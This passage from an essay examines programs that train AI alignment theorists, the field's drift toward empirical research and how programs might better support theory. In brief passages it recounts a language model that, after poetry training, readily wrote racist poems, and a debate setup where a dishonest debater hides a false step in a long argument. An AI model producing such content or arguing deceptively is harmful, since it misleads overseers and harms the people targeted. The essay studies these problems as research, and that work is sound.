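The organizers also favoured open-ended thinking over technical exercises because AI systems are getting very good at problems with a clear statement and a checkable answer. Demski told them that a recent Claude model had crossed "some sort of tipping point" for his own work. The organizers expect that people will still be needed mainly to find the right questions. If they are right, the mathematical strength that Iliad selects for will become somewhat less valuable, though theorists will still need enough of it to tell whether a machine's proof answers the question they asked.

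A month after the seminar, participants rated its effect on their understanding of alignment at 8.6 out of 10, and their willingness to recommend it at 9.1. These are self-ratings, and AFFINE doesn't report how many people answered. Some participants wanted careers in governance or communication and never meant to become theorists. AFFINE has scheduled a second seminar for January and is raising money for a longer fellowship.

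### Kosoy's agenda, the Moonshot program and a few other places

Kosoy has taught her theory of learning agents through MATS and PIBBSS, but has no standing program for it. She planned for her PIBBSS fellows to read and watch video lectures about her agenda, then do a project from a list. A typical project is to write a forum post explaining in more detail an idea that exists only in outline, perhaps with proofs of some basic results.

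In the first half of 2024, Kosoy's MATS fellows produced the paper on string machines and work on "infra-Bayesian haggling", according to ALTER (2024), an Israeli nonprofit that had hosted part of the research. An infra-Bayesian agent considers a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and plans for the worst of them. ALTER was separating from this work at the time, so training in Kosoy's agenda depends on whether larger programs give her places for fellows.

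The Moonshot Alignment Program ran for five weeks in August and September 2025 and had a track called Agent Foundations Theory, for building formal models of agents and values. Participants worked in small teams for at least ten hours a week, or 50 hours in total, a fifth of what the average Dovetail fellow worked in the first cohort before Altair extended it. The program had 166 applicants shortly before the deadline. It asked for strong empirical evidence that a method works, which is an odd requirement for theory work. The organizers planned a poster session at the end, but there is no public record of how many people joined the theory track or what they produced.

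Broader programs offer a few more places. In 2026, for instance, the Cambridge AI Safety Hub recruited Oxford mathematicians for a mentorship with more than 20 projects. One project applied category theory to Cartesian frames, a formal model of agents.

### Places per year

| Program | Places per year | Length | Mentors or teachers | Known outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI Summer Fellows (2015–2019) | About 14 | 2–3 weeks | MIRI and CFAR staff | Three MIRI researchers from 2015 |
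| Dovetail | 4–6 planned in 2025 | 10 weeks, up to a year for some | Altair and Harwood | Eight posts from the first cohort; at least five talks from the latest |
| Iliad Intensive | Six courses in 2026; 16 people in April, up to 30 possible | 3–4 weeks | About 20 people wrote the materials | Favourable feedback; no career data |
| Iliad Fellowship | Five cohorts starting in 2026, sizes unpublished | 11–14 weeks | Established researchers | None published |
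| AFFINE | 30 | One month | 19 | Self-ratings |
| Kosoy's training | A few, through MATS and PIBBSS | About three months | Kosoy | Forum posts and at least one paper |
| Moonshot theory track (2025) | Unknown | 5 weeks, part-time | Guides for some teams | None known |

For 2026, the six Intensives offer 96 places if each is the size of April's and 180 if each has 30 students. AFFINE adds 30 and Dovetail four to six. The Iliad Fellowship is the hardest to estimate. If each of its cohorts has 5 to 15 people, which is only a guess, it adds 25 to 75. The total is then between about 155 and 290, excluding Kosoy's fellows, who already count as MATS or PIBBSS fellows.

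This is an estimate of places, not people. Iliad encourages its best Intensive students to apply for the Fellowship, so some will take up two places. Some courses haven't run yet, and Iliad may not fill them. The figure also combines very different kinds of places. Between 126 and 210 are for a month or less of study, and only about 30 to 80 are for mentored research, where people normally find out whether they can do theory.

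Iliad accounts for roughly 80 to 90% of the total. Without it, about 35 places remain, 30 of them at AFFINE. Iliad and AFFINE are the only programs in the estimate devoted mainly to the foundations of alignment. Neither the Intensive nor the AFFINE seminar existed a year earlier. In 2025, someone who wanted to enter agent foundations through a dedicated program could apply for a handful of places at Dovetail or join a part-time sprint.

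### Who stays in theory

None of these programs has published how many of its participants still do theory a year later. It's too early for Iliad and AFFINE to have that figure. The 16 people who took the first Intensive won't be a year past it until spring 2027, when an organizer could look them up in a day or two.

MIRI's report on its 2015 fellows, which came out about a year after the program, gives the closest thing to a one-year figure. Three of at least 14 fellows had gone on to work for MIRI, two of them part-time. All three were probably theorists, since MIRI's research was still mostly theoretical then. MIRI didn't report whether the others did theory at universities or on their own, or returned to their previous jobs.

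At Dovetail, the fellow who came from AI Safety Camp was still working with Altair about a year after they met, and Altair expected to keep working with the first cohort through the extension. But he was paying them, so this shows only that people continue with theory while someone pays them to.

No program has counted how many people moved to experiments, or how many gave up because they couldn't find a paid position. Even a well-known theorist can go without an income for a while, as Demski did, and a recent fellow wouldn't have his reputation or readers who might support them. Before his first grant arrived, Altair was paying one future fellow out of his own pocket. He expected the grant to run out at the end of the extension, and planned to decide then whether to use his own money again.

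## Why trainees and programs move toward experiments

Altair's fellows kept doing theory while he could pay them, and Refine's participants wrote conceptual posts because Shimi had asked for them. The larger programs produce mostly experiments. The main possible explanations are that funders reward quick results, employers want experimenters, there are too few theorists to train successors, the whole field has moved toward experiments, and researchers have concluded that experiments are more useful.

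All five explanations are probably true to some extent. Employer demand is the best documented. Selection by funders is an elegant idea, but a test of it is hard to find.

### Selection by results

In a 2024 LessWrong post, "The Field of AI Alignment", John Wentworth, who had mentored three of MATS's early cohorts, described how a field could move toward easy problems without anyone deciding that it should. In his example, one newcomer takes on a hard problem and gets stuck, while another chooses an easy problem and solves it. When they look for funding, only the second has results to show.

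To illustrate how strong this effect could be with invented numbers, suppose 50 newcomers work on hard problems and 50 on easy ones. Each year, a person has a 10% chance of getting a result on a hard problem and a 70% chance on an easy one. If funders renew only the grants of people with results, 5 people with hard problems and 35 with easy ones remain after a year. The share working on hard problems falls from 50% to 12.5%, and to about 2% a year later, even though nobody has changed their mind about what matters. The people who remain also become the next mentors, so later newcomers will mostly hear about easy problems.

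MATS expects theory to take longer than experiments, so a funder who looks at results after a year will tend to favour experimenters. Theory isn't always slower, though. A fellow who extends someone else's theorem may have a result within months.

There is some evidence that funders prefer established research directions. In early 2024, MATS interviewed people who fund independent alignment researchers. The funders said they had plenty of talented applicants but wanted more proposals in a few established directions and fewer speculative new agendas. Theory papers from MATS also attract far fewer citations than experimental ones, which makes even successful theorists look less successful.

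Other cases fit poorly with the idea that funders simply reward results. The Long-Term Future Fund paid for Dovetail although Altair had no result of his own to show, and for Refine, where participants were supposed to invent speculative new agendas. Abram Demski struggled to find funding in 2024 despite his long record in agent foundations. Funders' opinions of particular fields and people seem to matter too, though three cases are too few to show how much.

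A grantmaker could test Wentworth's model by following its applicants for several years. If it renewed theorists' grants as often as experimenters' grants, both among people with results and among people without, theorists would be losing out only because they produce results more slowly. If it renewed the grants of theorists without results as often as those of experimenters with results, the model would be wrong.

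One can also accept Wentworth's model and deny that it describes a problem. Some researchers think fairly ordinary machine learning research could make the worst kinds of misalignment much less likely. They expect people to hand over most near-term decisions and labour to AI systems at some point, so they think it matters a great deal whether those systems are trustworthy. They also expect much of the research to become easier as more powerful models become available for experiments. On this view, the newcomer with the easy problem deserved the grant. Wentworth's mechanism could explain why a field prefers tractable problems, but it doesn't show that they are the wrong problems.

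### What employers want

MATS interviewed 31 people anonymously in the winter and spring of 2024, for between half an hour and two hours each. They included the funders, senior researchers, heads of organizations and policy experts. From the interviews, MATS distinguished three types of researcher. Ryan Kidd later used two of them, Connectors and Iterators, to explain why he funded PIBBSS.

MATS calls researchers who link theory with experiments *Connectors*, and its examples include Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger. *Iterators*, such as Ethan Perez and Neel Nanda, get results quickly and use them to choose the next experiment. *Amplifiers* know enough to be useful as researchers but are best at communicating and at managing people and projects.

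| Type of employer | Most wanted | Next |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at the largest AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical organizations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine learning engineers |
| Technical organizations with 10–30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

Connectors appear only once, ranked second. A theorist would usually be even harder to place than a Connector, because most Connectors can also design and run experiments. MATS's scheme has no type for someone who only proves theorems.

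Employers had practical reasons for mainly wanting Iterators. Safety teams at AI companies had a backlog of experiments and wanted people to work through it. Most small organizations existed to pursue one founder's ideas, so they needed people to test those ideas and had little use for a second visionary. One of the people behind the study recalled many interviewees saying something like "I want 50 more iterators, 10 amplifiers to manage them, and 1-2 connectors", which would make Connectors about 2 or 3% of new hires. University researchers valued Connectors more, especially for connecting today's language models with older ideas about AI, but they also mainly wanted Iterators.

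MATS also found Connectors much harder to train. A technically able person who is given a problem and a supportive community can become a useful Iterator fairly soon. Connectors need a long time to absorb and argue about different models of the alignment problem, preferably with experienced researchers, who have little time. Connectors may produce almost nothing during this period. A program that has to report results every year therefore has reason to favor Iterators, who are quicker to train and easier to place.

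The interviews have an obvious bias, because MATS asked people who already ran or worked in organizations. One reader compared this to asking a company how many chief executives it wants. MATS had deliberately said little about the people needed to found new organizations, yet several theorists have made their careers by founding them, including Adam Shai at Simplex and Tamsin Leake at Orthogonal. The interviewees also disagreed about what the field would need in future, so a preference from 2024 may not last.

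Another reader suspected that 100 people working on one research direction would already have made its easiest discoveries. MATS's side replied that many agendas could each absorb more than 100 Iterators if they had enough managers and money. That may be true, but organizations without enough managers don't offer jobs to everyone they would like to hire.

AI companies have since begun training people for this kind of work themselves. Anthropic started a fellowship in early 2025 and has had more than 200 fellows. They spend four months on "empirical research questions" that fit the company's priorities. Mentors propose projects, and each fellow picks one and develops it with the mentor. Anthropic expects public output, such as a paper, and provides about $15,000 of computing a month.

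Anthropic says that over 65% of its fellows have published work from the fellowship and that over 35% of those in past cohorts have joined the company full-time. No theory program has a comparable record. Applicants don't need a doctorate or experience in machine learning, and successful fellows have come from physics and mathematics, so Anthropic is recruiting some of the people Iliad and PIBBSS want.

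OpenAI (2026) announced a similar fellowship in April. It runs from September 2026 to February 2027, and its priority areas include safety evaluation, robustness and the oversight of AI agents. OpenAI is especially interested in "empirically grounded" work and expects each fellow to finish a substantial piece of research, "such as a paper, benchmark, or dataset". Of these three examples, only the paper could be a theorist's work.

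These fellowships may be speeding up the move toward experiments, because someone who had learned to prove theorems would need a strong reason to turn down a well-funded four-month fellowship that often leads to a job. They can't have started the move, because both papers that MATS lists for summer 2022 were already empirical.

Researchers can also change direction after a company hires them. Geoffrey Irving, who helped develop the debate proposal described in the first section, has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In *Resolution (fka Sequent)* (2026), he and his colleagues announced Resolution, a nonprofit that will combine theory and experiments. They said they were staying out of the AI companies partly because most safety research there had narrowed to a few approaches, nearly all empirical. A company might promise a researcher freedom to try something else, but urgent work on current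 models would be hard to refuse. They worried that the same thing could happen at Resolution.

The idea that trainees move toward experiments because of employers would be less plausible if trainees who had no contact with AI companies, and no wish to work at one, did so just as often. Programs don't publish careers data that would show whether this happens.

### Few mentors and few jobs

Theory trainees usually need a theorist to supervise them and somewhere to work afterwards, and both are scarce. Nguyen and peterbarnett (2026), in *PSA*, tried to list everyone they knew of who was working directly on aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). They named the Alignment Research Center, probably Resolution, parts of Google DeepMind, and scattered people working at universities or alone. They thought most other safety researchers contributed indirectly, for example by evaluating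 dangerous capabilities, assessing risks or studying how misalignment arises.

Nguyen and peterbarnett originally claimed in their post's title that almost nobody was working on alignment. They later called that title unnecessarily provocative and changed it to say that almost nobody was working *directly* on *superintelligent* alignment. They had written the post quickly, after talking to someone who assumed that much of the safety community did such work. They weren't confident about where to draw the line. They also weren't criticizing anyone, and neither of them works on alignment.

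One commenter on *PSA* estimated that "probably a few hundred people" do direct alignment work, fewer than many would expect but far more than almost nobody. The estimate included research on supervising AI systems, how they generalize from training, interpretability and testing models for bad behaviour. Other commenters named groups missing from the list, including MIRI, Softmax and CORAL. One asked why debate research at Google DeepMind counted when similar work elsewhere didn't.

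Most of this argument was about the word "alignment". It makes less difference to the number of theorists, because the research the commenter added is mostly empirical. The original list isn't a count of theorists either, since work on debate can involve a lot of experiments. Even with the additions, the list contains few places where a new theorist could get a job, and MIRI, the best known, gave up its agent foundations team in 2024.

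Several programs share the same few mentors, so if Demski or Vanessa Kosoy stopped teaching, more than one program would lose a theorist. The large number of Theory applicants on MATS's waiting list suggests a shortage of places.

This explanation would be wrong if theory mentors often had places they couldn't fill. There's no sign of that at MATS, though the first Iliad Intensive was much easier to get into and AFFINE had plenty of mentors for its seminar. It seems fairly easy to find someone to teach you theory for a month and much harder to find someone to supervise you for a year or pay you afterwards.

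Resolution could change the job market. Its founders wrote in *Resolution (fka Sequent)* that no large alignment organization focused on theory existed. They want 40 to 80 staff within two years and hope to raise an initial $100–150 million. Two weeks after the launch, Irving announced the first hiring round in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*.

Beginners may gain little from Resolution at first, because it plans to hire experienced researchers and doesn't currently intend to train people who need much mentoring. Its founders admit that it could compete for people who would otherwise start new organizations, and that beginners might have fewer opportunities. Two of the founders, Daniel Murfet and Jesse Hoogland, have led a stream at MATS. If Resolution leaves them less time for fellows, trainees could lose mentors in the short run even as theory jobs increase.

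In the longer run, a large employer might encourage more people to take up theory. A student deciding whether to spend two years learning singular learning theory would at least know of an employer that might hire her afterward.

### The whole field moved

Training programs take most of their mentors from the existing field. If the field becomes more empirical, a program that chooses mentors the same way every year will become more empirical too, even if its organizers like theory as much as before.

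A database posted on LessWrong in 2026 gives some idea of the shift toward empirical work. It contains 323 events in AI safety from 2005 to June 2026, such as the founding of an organization, a grant or an important paper. The share of events classed as "foundations and strategy" fell from 67% in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026. Technical safety rose to about 60%, mainly through empirical subjects such as interpretability and evaluations.

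The percentages exaggerate the decline of theory. The database has only nine events for 2005–2013, so 67% is six events. It has 82 for 2024–2026, leaving out grants, and 6% of those is about five. The number of events in foundations and strategy therefore hardly changed, while other events rose from three to about 77. Experiments could have come to dominate the field even if no theorists left it.

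Even the counts are unreliable. The compiler collected recent events in much more detail than early ones and warned that the totals partly reflect how much searching went into each period. Most of the early events are foundings of institutes, not research results. "Foundations and strategy" also covers forecasting and broad arguments about the future of humanity, so an event in that category may be unrelated to alignment theory.

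The database's record of recent theory work also looks incomplete. Its agent foundations category lists only one event after 2021, MIRI's change of mission in 2024. The compiler may have missed Dovetail, the Iliad Intensive and the AFFINE seminar, or put them under field-building. Someone relying on that category would think agent foundations had almost disappeared, when more people than ever were training for it.

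Paper counts in the same analysis show the growth of empirical work more clearly. A search for preprints on mechanistic interpretability and closely related methods found about 34 from 2020 and 657 from 2025. For reinforcement learning from human feedback, which companies now routinely use to train language models, the count rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025. The counts depend on the choice of keywords, and many of the papers have little to do with safety, but keyword choice can't explain growth this large.

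The interpretability figures also count against the idea that grants drove the change. The database records only about $1 million in grants specifically for interpretability, one of the fastest-growing subjects. Companies, universities and general grants to organizations must have paid for most interpretability research. Wentworth's mechanism may still apply to independent researchers, who are only part of the field.

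Programs became more empirical because the wider field did, after language models became good enough to be interesting to study and anyone with a modest budget could run experiments on them. That was much less true in 2015, when MIRI began its summer program. If this explanation is right, programs that choose mentors without regard to the wider field should stay theoretical for longer. Agent foundations programs have done so, but they are a weak test because they also select people who already want to do theory.

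### Whether experiments are the better choice

Some people choose experiments over theory because they think experiments will help more. In 2022 Ajeya Cotra, who was well known for her work on forecasting powerful AI, argued that the vast majority of the technical work needed to prevent an AI takeover would be empirical, both in hours and in the credit it would eventually deserve. If two researchers shared her view of the problem, she would usually be more excited about the one doing machine learning experiments.

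Cotra was sceptical of most alignment theory she had seen. The main exception was the work of the Alignment Research Center, which her husband had founded, and she said she would understand if others were sceptical of that too. She agreed that the early arguments for taking AI risk seriously had been very valuable, but she thought attempts to solve the problem through theory, such as MIRI's work on logical inductors, had been much less useful.

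She also complained that many experimenters focused on difficulties she didn't consider central. But she defended some unexciting papers, arguing that researchers had to start somewhere. For example, early work on getting AI systems to criticize each other's answers taught readers little about the alignment problem, but it could help companies build a reliable method later, just as building a crude first version of a machine makes the second easier.

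Another participant in that discussion thought five years of empirical alignment research had mainly made AI more capable, with almost no progress on alignment except perhaps in interpretability. The two may have been judging different things. A paper that makes an existing training method 10% better may be quite useful to an engineer but offers little to a researcher looking for insight into the hardest part of the problem.

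*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* argued more bluntly that alignment is a machine learning problem and that abstract work on decision theory, cut off from real machine learning systems, won't solve it. A reader objected that early theorists had hoped to design new kinds of AI that would be easier to align, and had never expected to apply a theorem about decision theory to a language model. This is a fair defence of their reasoning at the time, but it doesn't help much if companies keep building language models.

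#### Theory and language models

A commenter on *PSA* thought theory was in a slump because of how AI had progressed. Five years earlier, according to the commenter, people had assumed that building human-level AI would require a deep understanding of intelligence, which might also show them how to control it. Developers then made enormous progress with more data, more computing power and a lot of trial and error, so it was no longer obvious where an abstract theory of alignment would fit in. The commenter thought a useful question now would be whether people can catch a model misbehaving by reading its written reasoning.

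Another reply pointed out that some theorists had expected this. Its writer quoted their own argument from ten years earlier that large neural networks might reach human-level intelligence without new insight into how intelligence works, and that alignment researchers should concentrate on this possibility. The reply also gave the Alignment Research Center as an example of theory that does fit language models, because the center's methods are meant to apply to them.

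Simplex's theory and singular learning theory both apply to neural networks, and both have attracted money, staff and students. Demski's questions about trust are further from anything a company could measure today. The slump may therefore be mainly in agent foundations and in conceptual work without an obvious application, while theory about neural networks may be doing rather well.

One commenter also claimed that every major science since the 18th century had grown out of trial and error guided by a narrow understanding, and that deep theory came later. Canning came about 50 years before the germ theory that explained it, and steam engines about a century before thermodynamics. Others offered counterexamples: general relativity, most of which Einstein worked out before anyone could test it, and stealth aircraft, whose designers had to calculate which shapes would reflect little radar.

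I doubt that counting these examples would settle anything, because when an early steam engine exploded, other people could build a better one. If a superintelligent system turned against people, they might not be able to try again. A theory would be especially valuable in that case, since understanding why a method works can help someone get it right the first time.

#### Evidence from weaker systems

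Irving worries about the jump from current systems to superintelligent ones. In June 2026 he told Tom Reed, a host at the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, that he expects a "phase shift" somewhere beyond human ability. All the evidence companies have comes from models that people can still supervise fairly well. A model that behaves well under those conditions might behave very differently once its supervisors can't follow what it is doing.

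He gave an example of good behaviour in one kind of task not carrying over to another. In about 2022 he had worked at Google DeepMind on Sparrow, a language model trained mainly to answer factual questions, which was fairly good at not saying racist things. After the researchers also trained it to write poetry, it still answered factual questions politely but would readily write horrible racist poems.

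Reed suggested a more capable model would surely make the connection. Irving agreed generalization might improve with capability, but he didn't want to depend on it. He had recently seen a current Claude model mistake a question about his rental contract for something like a cyberattack. A single old anecdote about poetry can't show how superintelligence will behave, but the companies can't rule out a similar failure in a superintelligent model by testing weaker ones.

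Irving's alternative is to study future systems indirectly, either by designing small experiments around a difficulty researchers expect to appear later, or by writing down a mathematical model of a superintelligent system and asking whether a safety method would work on it. For instance, current models can debate for only a few turns before their accuracy drops sharply, so nobody can yet test a debate with hundreds of turns, but a theorist can analyse one on paper.

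The history of debate, a method meant to make lies easy to expose, shows why theorists need experiments. At OpenAI, Beth Barnes had people debate physics problems before a judge who didn't know the answers. She found and fixed several flaws in the rules, then got stuck on one. A dishonest debater could give an argument so long and complicated that neither side knew where the mistake was. The honest debater could object that something must be wrong, but couldn't say where when the dishonest debater asked.

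Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, only one of them is false, and the judge has time to check one. If the honest debater has to guess which step to challenge, the judge will find the mistake 0.1% of the time. Once Barnes had found this problem, it was easy to describe mathematically, and according to Irving nobody has a good solution. An experiment on people therefore exposed a gap in a theory about superintelligent AI and gave theorists a better-defined problem to work on.

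Defenders of experiments also have a reasonable answer to the worry about superintelligence. Aligning systems slightly more capable than people might be enough, provided those systems then have time to help align their successors. Researchers may then not need a method that works at every level of ability, and they would have to extrapolate much less far from current models. But Irving's question would come up again at every step, because people would be applying what they had learned from one system to another that no one had studied.

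I find Irving's argument a convincing reason for the field to do more theory, but not a reason to expect any particular theory to work. Cotra could accept most of it and still be sceptical of what theorists have produced. Both positions favour people who can move between theory and experiment, which may be why so many programs now look for them.

Neither position shows why particular trainees changed direction. Someone who takes a job running experiments will often come to believe that experiments are important. To find out whether the change of mind or the change of work came first, a program could ask participants on arrival what kind of research they think is most useful and ask again a few years later. Considered judgement would be a good explanation if most people changed their minds before changing their work, but it would look more like a justification if they changed their minds afterwards.

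### When theory is hard to judge

Wentworth thinks the field's incentives favour easy problems over hard ones. A critic in an online discussion of alignment research complained that the incentives on alignment forums favour bad theory. The critic argued that machine learning conferences have at least some shared standards of rigour, while fashion and personality have too much influence on which research people admire on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum.

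According to this critic, a newcomer can gain status there by inventing a research direction with exciting new terminology, or by using impressive-looking mathematics that doesn't lead to a useful conclusion. Untestable philosophical arguments may work just as well if established researchers approve of them. The critic thought the damage might be limited because many people in the field believe humanity's future depends on their research and wouldn't want to distract others from better work.

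The critic was describing incentives and didn't measure how common such work is. But the worry is realistic for training programs. An experimenter who makes a large mistake may find out when someone else fails to reproduce the result, while a trainee with a confused theory may hear only that it is promising, especially if the people judging it share the confusion.

Cautious organizers might value good theory highly but not trust themselves to recognize it, which would give them another reason to prefer experiments. In that case, accepting fewer theory projects would be sensible, and better judges would help more than extra funding. Mathematical work is somewhat easier to judge because other people can check a proof, though a correct proof may still answer a question that doesn't matter.

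AI systems that can prove theorems may make that last difficulty more important. In *Resolution (fka Sequent)*, Irving and his colleagues argued that theory will make automated alignment research more useful, because people can use proofs as well as experiments to reject false leads. They thought models had recently become much better at mathematics but were still worse than the best researchers at choosing which definitions to use and which theorems to prove.

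*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports success on ten alignment failures that public benchmarks or automated auditing tools can measure, but warns that the results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. Automation could therefore replace people who run routine experiments as well as those who fill in the details of proofs. That would lend some support to the AFFINE organizers' view that people will mainly be needed to find the right questions. Resolution's founders say researchers learn to find such questions through long experience and intensive mentoring, which are hard for a new theorist to get.

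## Program features that help theorists develop

A program can decide whom to admit, how to test them, how long to keep them, how to mentor them, how to judge their work and what to offer them afterwards, but it can't change which skills AI companies pay for. No program is known to have compared how many theorists two versions of any of these choices produced. The evidence is mostly the opinions of people who have trained theorists, plus a few comparisons between cohorts.

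| Choice | What seems to favour theorists | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission | Research experience and a prior interest in the problem | Some would have done theory anyway | Comparisons between PIBBSS cohorts, Altair's impressions |
| Testing | A research proposal defended in an interview | A theorist's time for each applicant | Organizers' opinions |
| Length | A year or more | Far fewer places | Altair's experience with two groups |
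| Mentoring | A choice among problems the mentor suggests | Fewer original agendas | Accounts by a few trainees |
| Output | Talks and write-ups instead of a paper | Slow work is hard to tell from failure | Conflicting advice |
| Afterwards | Paid time to continue | Money | A MATS follow-up that doesn't separate theorists |

### Whom to admit

A program can admit mathematically strong students, people with doctorates or established scientists. Experience seems to help people finish research. PIBBSS fellows were more senior on average in 2024 than in 2023, and PIBBSS reported more research that was ready to publish. But the share of clearly theoretical projects fell over the same period.

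Wentworth thinks experience with related problems is especially useful. He spent about five years on questions close to agency before he turned to alignment, and thought this had saved him three or four years of bad ideas. He also noticed that philosophers tended to get past the usual beginners' mistakes quickly. Spending five years to save at most four is not worthwhile for the person doing it, but a program that recruits someone who already has this experience benefits without spending that time.

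Interest in the subject matters too, because a theorist may work for a long time without a result. In *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship*, Altair observed that most of his applicants either already belonged in spirit to the agent foundations community or were applying to anything vaguely connected with AI. He turned down people from the second group. The drawback of choosing committed people is that many would have tried theory without the program.

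### How to test them

Coding tests are easy to mark, but they measure a skill some theorists never use, and at MATS they didn't predict mentors' later ratings of fellows. A written proof is a more relevant test, and a mathematician can check it fairly quickly. However, the applicant needs a precise statement to prove, and much of the work in agent foundations is finding such a statement. According to MATS, a theory-minded mentor in London prefers fellows who can do productive research without formal problem statements.

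Because AI systems can now prove theorems, take-home proofs are weaker evidence of an applicant's ability. MATS forbids fellowship applicants from using language models to write any part of their application unless a particular test allows it, but such a rule is hard to enforce.

Judging applicants by an essay could select good writers and turn away good theorists. In *MATS Models*, his 2022 account of how he taught his fellows, Wentworth called theoretical ability the hardest research skill to recognize. Machine learning experience on a résumé is decent evidence that someone can run experiments, and a good writing sample shows that someone can write, but aspiring theorists usually explain their ideas badly. Altair was also struck by how little writing ability had to do with research ability in the two groups he had led.

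Some mentors select applicants based on past work. Murfet and Hoogland look for publications by default, according to MATS's *Dan Murfet, Jesse Hoogland*. This takes little of their time but makes it hard for beginners to get in.

A work trial is closest to the job itself. Besides its paid research proposal, Dovetail treats the whole ten-week fellowship as a trial for a one-year place. The interview about the proposal should show whether applicants understand it, even if a friend or a language model helped write it. Neel Nanda runs a similar trial for experimenters, an exploration phase after which he chooses who will continue. *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open* reports that the median participant rated this phase 1.5 to 2.5 times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done. Applicants rejected after such a trial at least learn something from it. But a few weeks reveal less about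 a theorist than about an experimenter, and a theory mentor may not have time to supervise many people she won't keep.

### How long to keep them

Dovetail's organizers estimated in 2025 that newcomers need about six weeks to learn enough agent foundations to see how the concepts relate to the research problems. That leaves four weeks of a ten-week fellowship, and they don't expect results in that time. Altair's earlier estimate was three months.

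Wentworth was more optimistic about short programs. He guessed, from very limited data, that most newcomers take about five years to get from their first bad idea to something plausibly useful. After training about a dozen people in summer 2022, he thought the program had saved the median participant about three of those years. But he was judging the quality of their project ideas, and having a good idea for a theory takes much less time than working it out.

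MATS fellows who have shown strong research potential can apply for an extension, which provides another 6 to 12 months of funding and mentoring and begins about two weeks after the main program. About 80% of applicants in recent cohorts were accepted, so a theorist who has only just understood her problem by week ten has a good chance of continuing. That figure excludes any fellows who were discouraged from applying because they had nothing to show yet.

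MATS reported that 75% of the 36 fellows in its spring 2024 extension published results as a paper, a forum post or code, and that 57% of these got into a conference. Counting forum posts is fair to theorists, but MATS doesn't say how many of the 36 did theory. The fellows had also done well enough in the main program to get an extension, so many might have published without the extra months.

#### The MATS Residency

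In August 2026, MATS announced the MATS Residency, a program of 6 to 24 months for up to 30 people a year. Residents pursue their own research agendas for $155,000 to $285,000 a year plus benefits, according to MATS's *A home for long-horizon AI safety research that reduces catastrophic risk*. They can choose between three tracks, described in MATS's *Bridge, Anchor, and Incubation*:

- *Bridge* is mainly for experienced people from other fields. It lasts 6 to 24 months, and those new to AI safety begin with an orientation week.
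- *Anchor* is a staff research position of one to two years for people who want to pursue a long project independently.
- *Incubation* is for people starting a new research agenda or organization. It lasts 6 to 24 months, and applicants have to submit a plan for the first 90 days, including what would make them stop or change direction.

Anchor seems to suit theorists best, because MATS doesn't want "some arbitrary cadence of writing" to interrupt residents' work. Incubation has much the same purpose as Refine but lasts up to eight times as long. MATS expects Incubation applicants to have a record of safety-relevant research. Bridge could suit a mathematician or physicist who needs longer than the three months PIBBSS offers.

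Applicants to the Residency need a substantial body of work, but it doesn't have to be published. For Bridge, it can come from another field. The Residency could therefore have kept a theorist like Demski in the field when he lost his job in 2024. It may also turn some established scientists into alignment theorists, but it won't help a student who has never done research.

Theorists may also get only a few of the 30 places. *Three intake windows. Rolling start dates* lists the research areas that most interest MATS: the safe automation of alignment research, safety cases and evaluations (along with strategy and governance), and the safety of AI agents. Someone like Demski could probably argue that their work fits the first or third, and MATS welcomes other proposals. The first application window closes on 31 October 2026. MATS plans to choose residents by the end of the year and start in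 early 2027, so the Residency has no results yet.

### Joining a mentor's agenda or forming one's own

A trainee who joins a mentor's agenda gets a ready-made problem and someone who can tell when she has gone wrong. Forming her own agenda teaches her to choose problems, which she will eventually need to do, but it may take the whole program.

Wentworth put his summer 2022 fellows in teams of three, with a theorist, an experimentalist and someone to help the other two explain their ideas and write them up. He reasoned that nearly all possible theories are wrong and experiments can rule out many of them quickly, but researchers need a theory to know which experiments are worth running. Few people are good at both theory and experiments. His teams were likely to produce work that combined the two, even though he is a theorist.

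He also taught specific skills. In one exercise, a trainee turns an everyday story into a mathematical conjecture. Suppose she wants ten friends to come to a party. If each friend could do any of 100 things that evening (an invented number), there are 100^10 possible combinations, and only one of them is the party. For the party to happen, she has to send everyone the same time and place.

From a story about a party, a theorist might guess that any system that steers the world into a small set of outcomes must choose actions that are consistent with one another. She then has to define "outcome" and "consistent" mathematically, and check that the definitions still hold when she changes details that don't matter to the story, such as moving the party to Friday. Her partner keeps asking for concrete examples but tries not to contribute ideas, because it's easy to accidentally replace someone's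 half-formed intuition.

A participant in the next program described six weeks of these workshops in *Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth*. The group met online four days a week, usually for about an hour. The participant struggled with the experiments, found the conjecture exercise exciting and decided that they preferred theory and writing. In his reply, Wentworth admitted that many exercises had needed more time and said he thought he had run the conjecture workshop badly, because many people defined a concept without claiming that anything followed from it. A similar exercise might make a good admissions test, since it would show who can get from a vague idea to a claim.

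Trainees who are free to choose their projects can end up doing experiments even when their mentor is a theorist. In *How (not) to choose a research project*, Garrett, Chu and Johannes described their first three weeks with Wentworth in 2022. They first looked for a general way to find exact definitions of intuitive concepts such as roundness, hoping to apply it to concepts like agency. Wentworth called this the best idea he had heard yet, but it was one of the first he had looked at, and the others were worse. The trainees dropped the idea after some reading and a conversation with another researcher.

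Their next idea was to improve information theory using logical induction or infra-Bayesianism. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, asked for a concrete example of how this would help solve alignment, and they didn't have one. They finally decided to study how a language model's weights change during reinforcement learning, because reinforcement learning seemed to make models behave more like agents. A reader doubted that they could separate agency from everything else that changes in training, and suggested starting with much smaller models.

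Garrett and colleagues concluded that their two theoretical ideas had too little contact with reality, and they may well have been right. But three beginners with a few weeks to find a project will usually find an experiment easier to defend, and a mentor who had given them a good theoretical problem might have kept them on theory.

A mentor can also have too much influence. Wentworth had his trainees practise predicting his objections. Chu found that she had better ideas when she wore his hat and pretended to be him. Another researcher worried that exercises like this make people think in a crude version of their mentor's terms. Wentworth replied that his trainees could predict his objections and still disagree with them.

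Some mentors take a middle course. The mentor in London discusses several problems with each fellow and lets them try each one before choosing. According to MATS, most fellows at the Alignment Research Center work on more than one project, and some have more than one mentor. These arrangements give beginners some practice in judging problems without asking them to invent one, and are probably the best option for a ten-week program. Forming an agenda makes more sense for someone who has a year or two.

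### How to judge output

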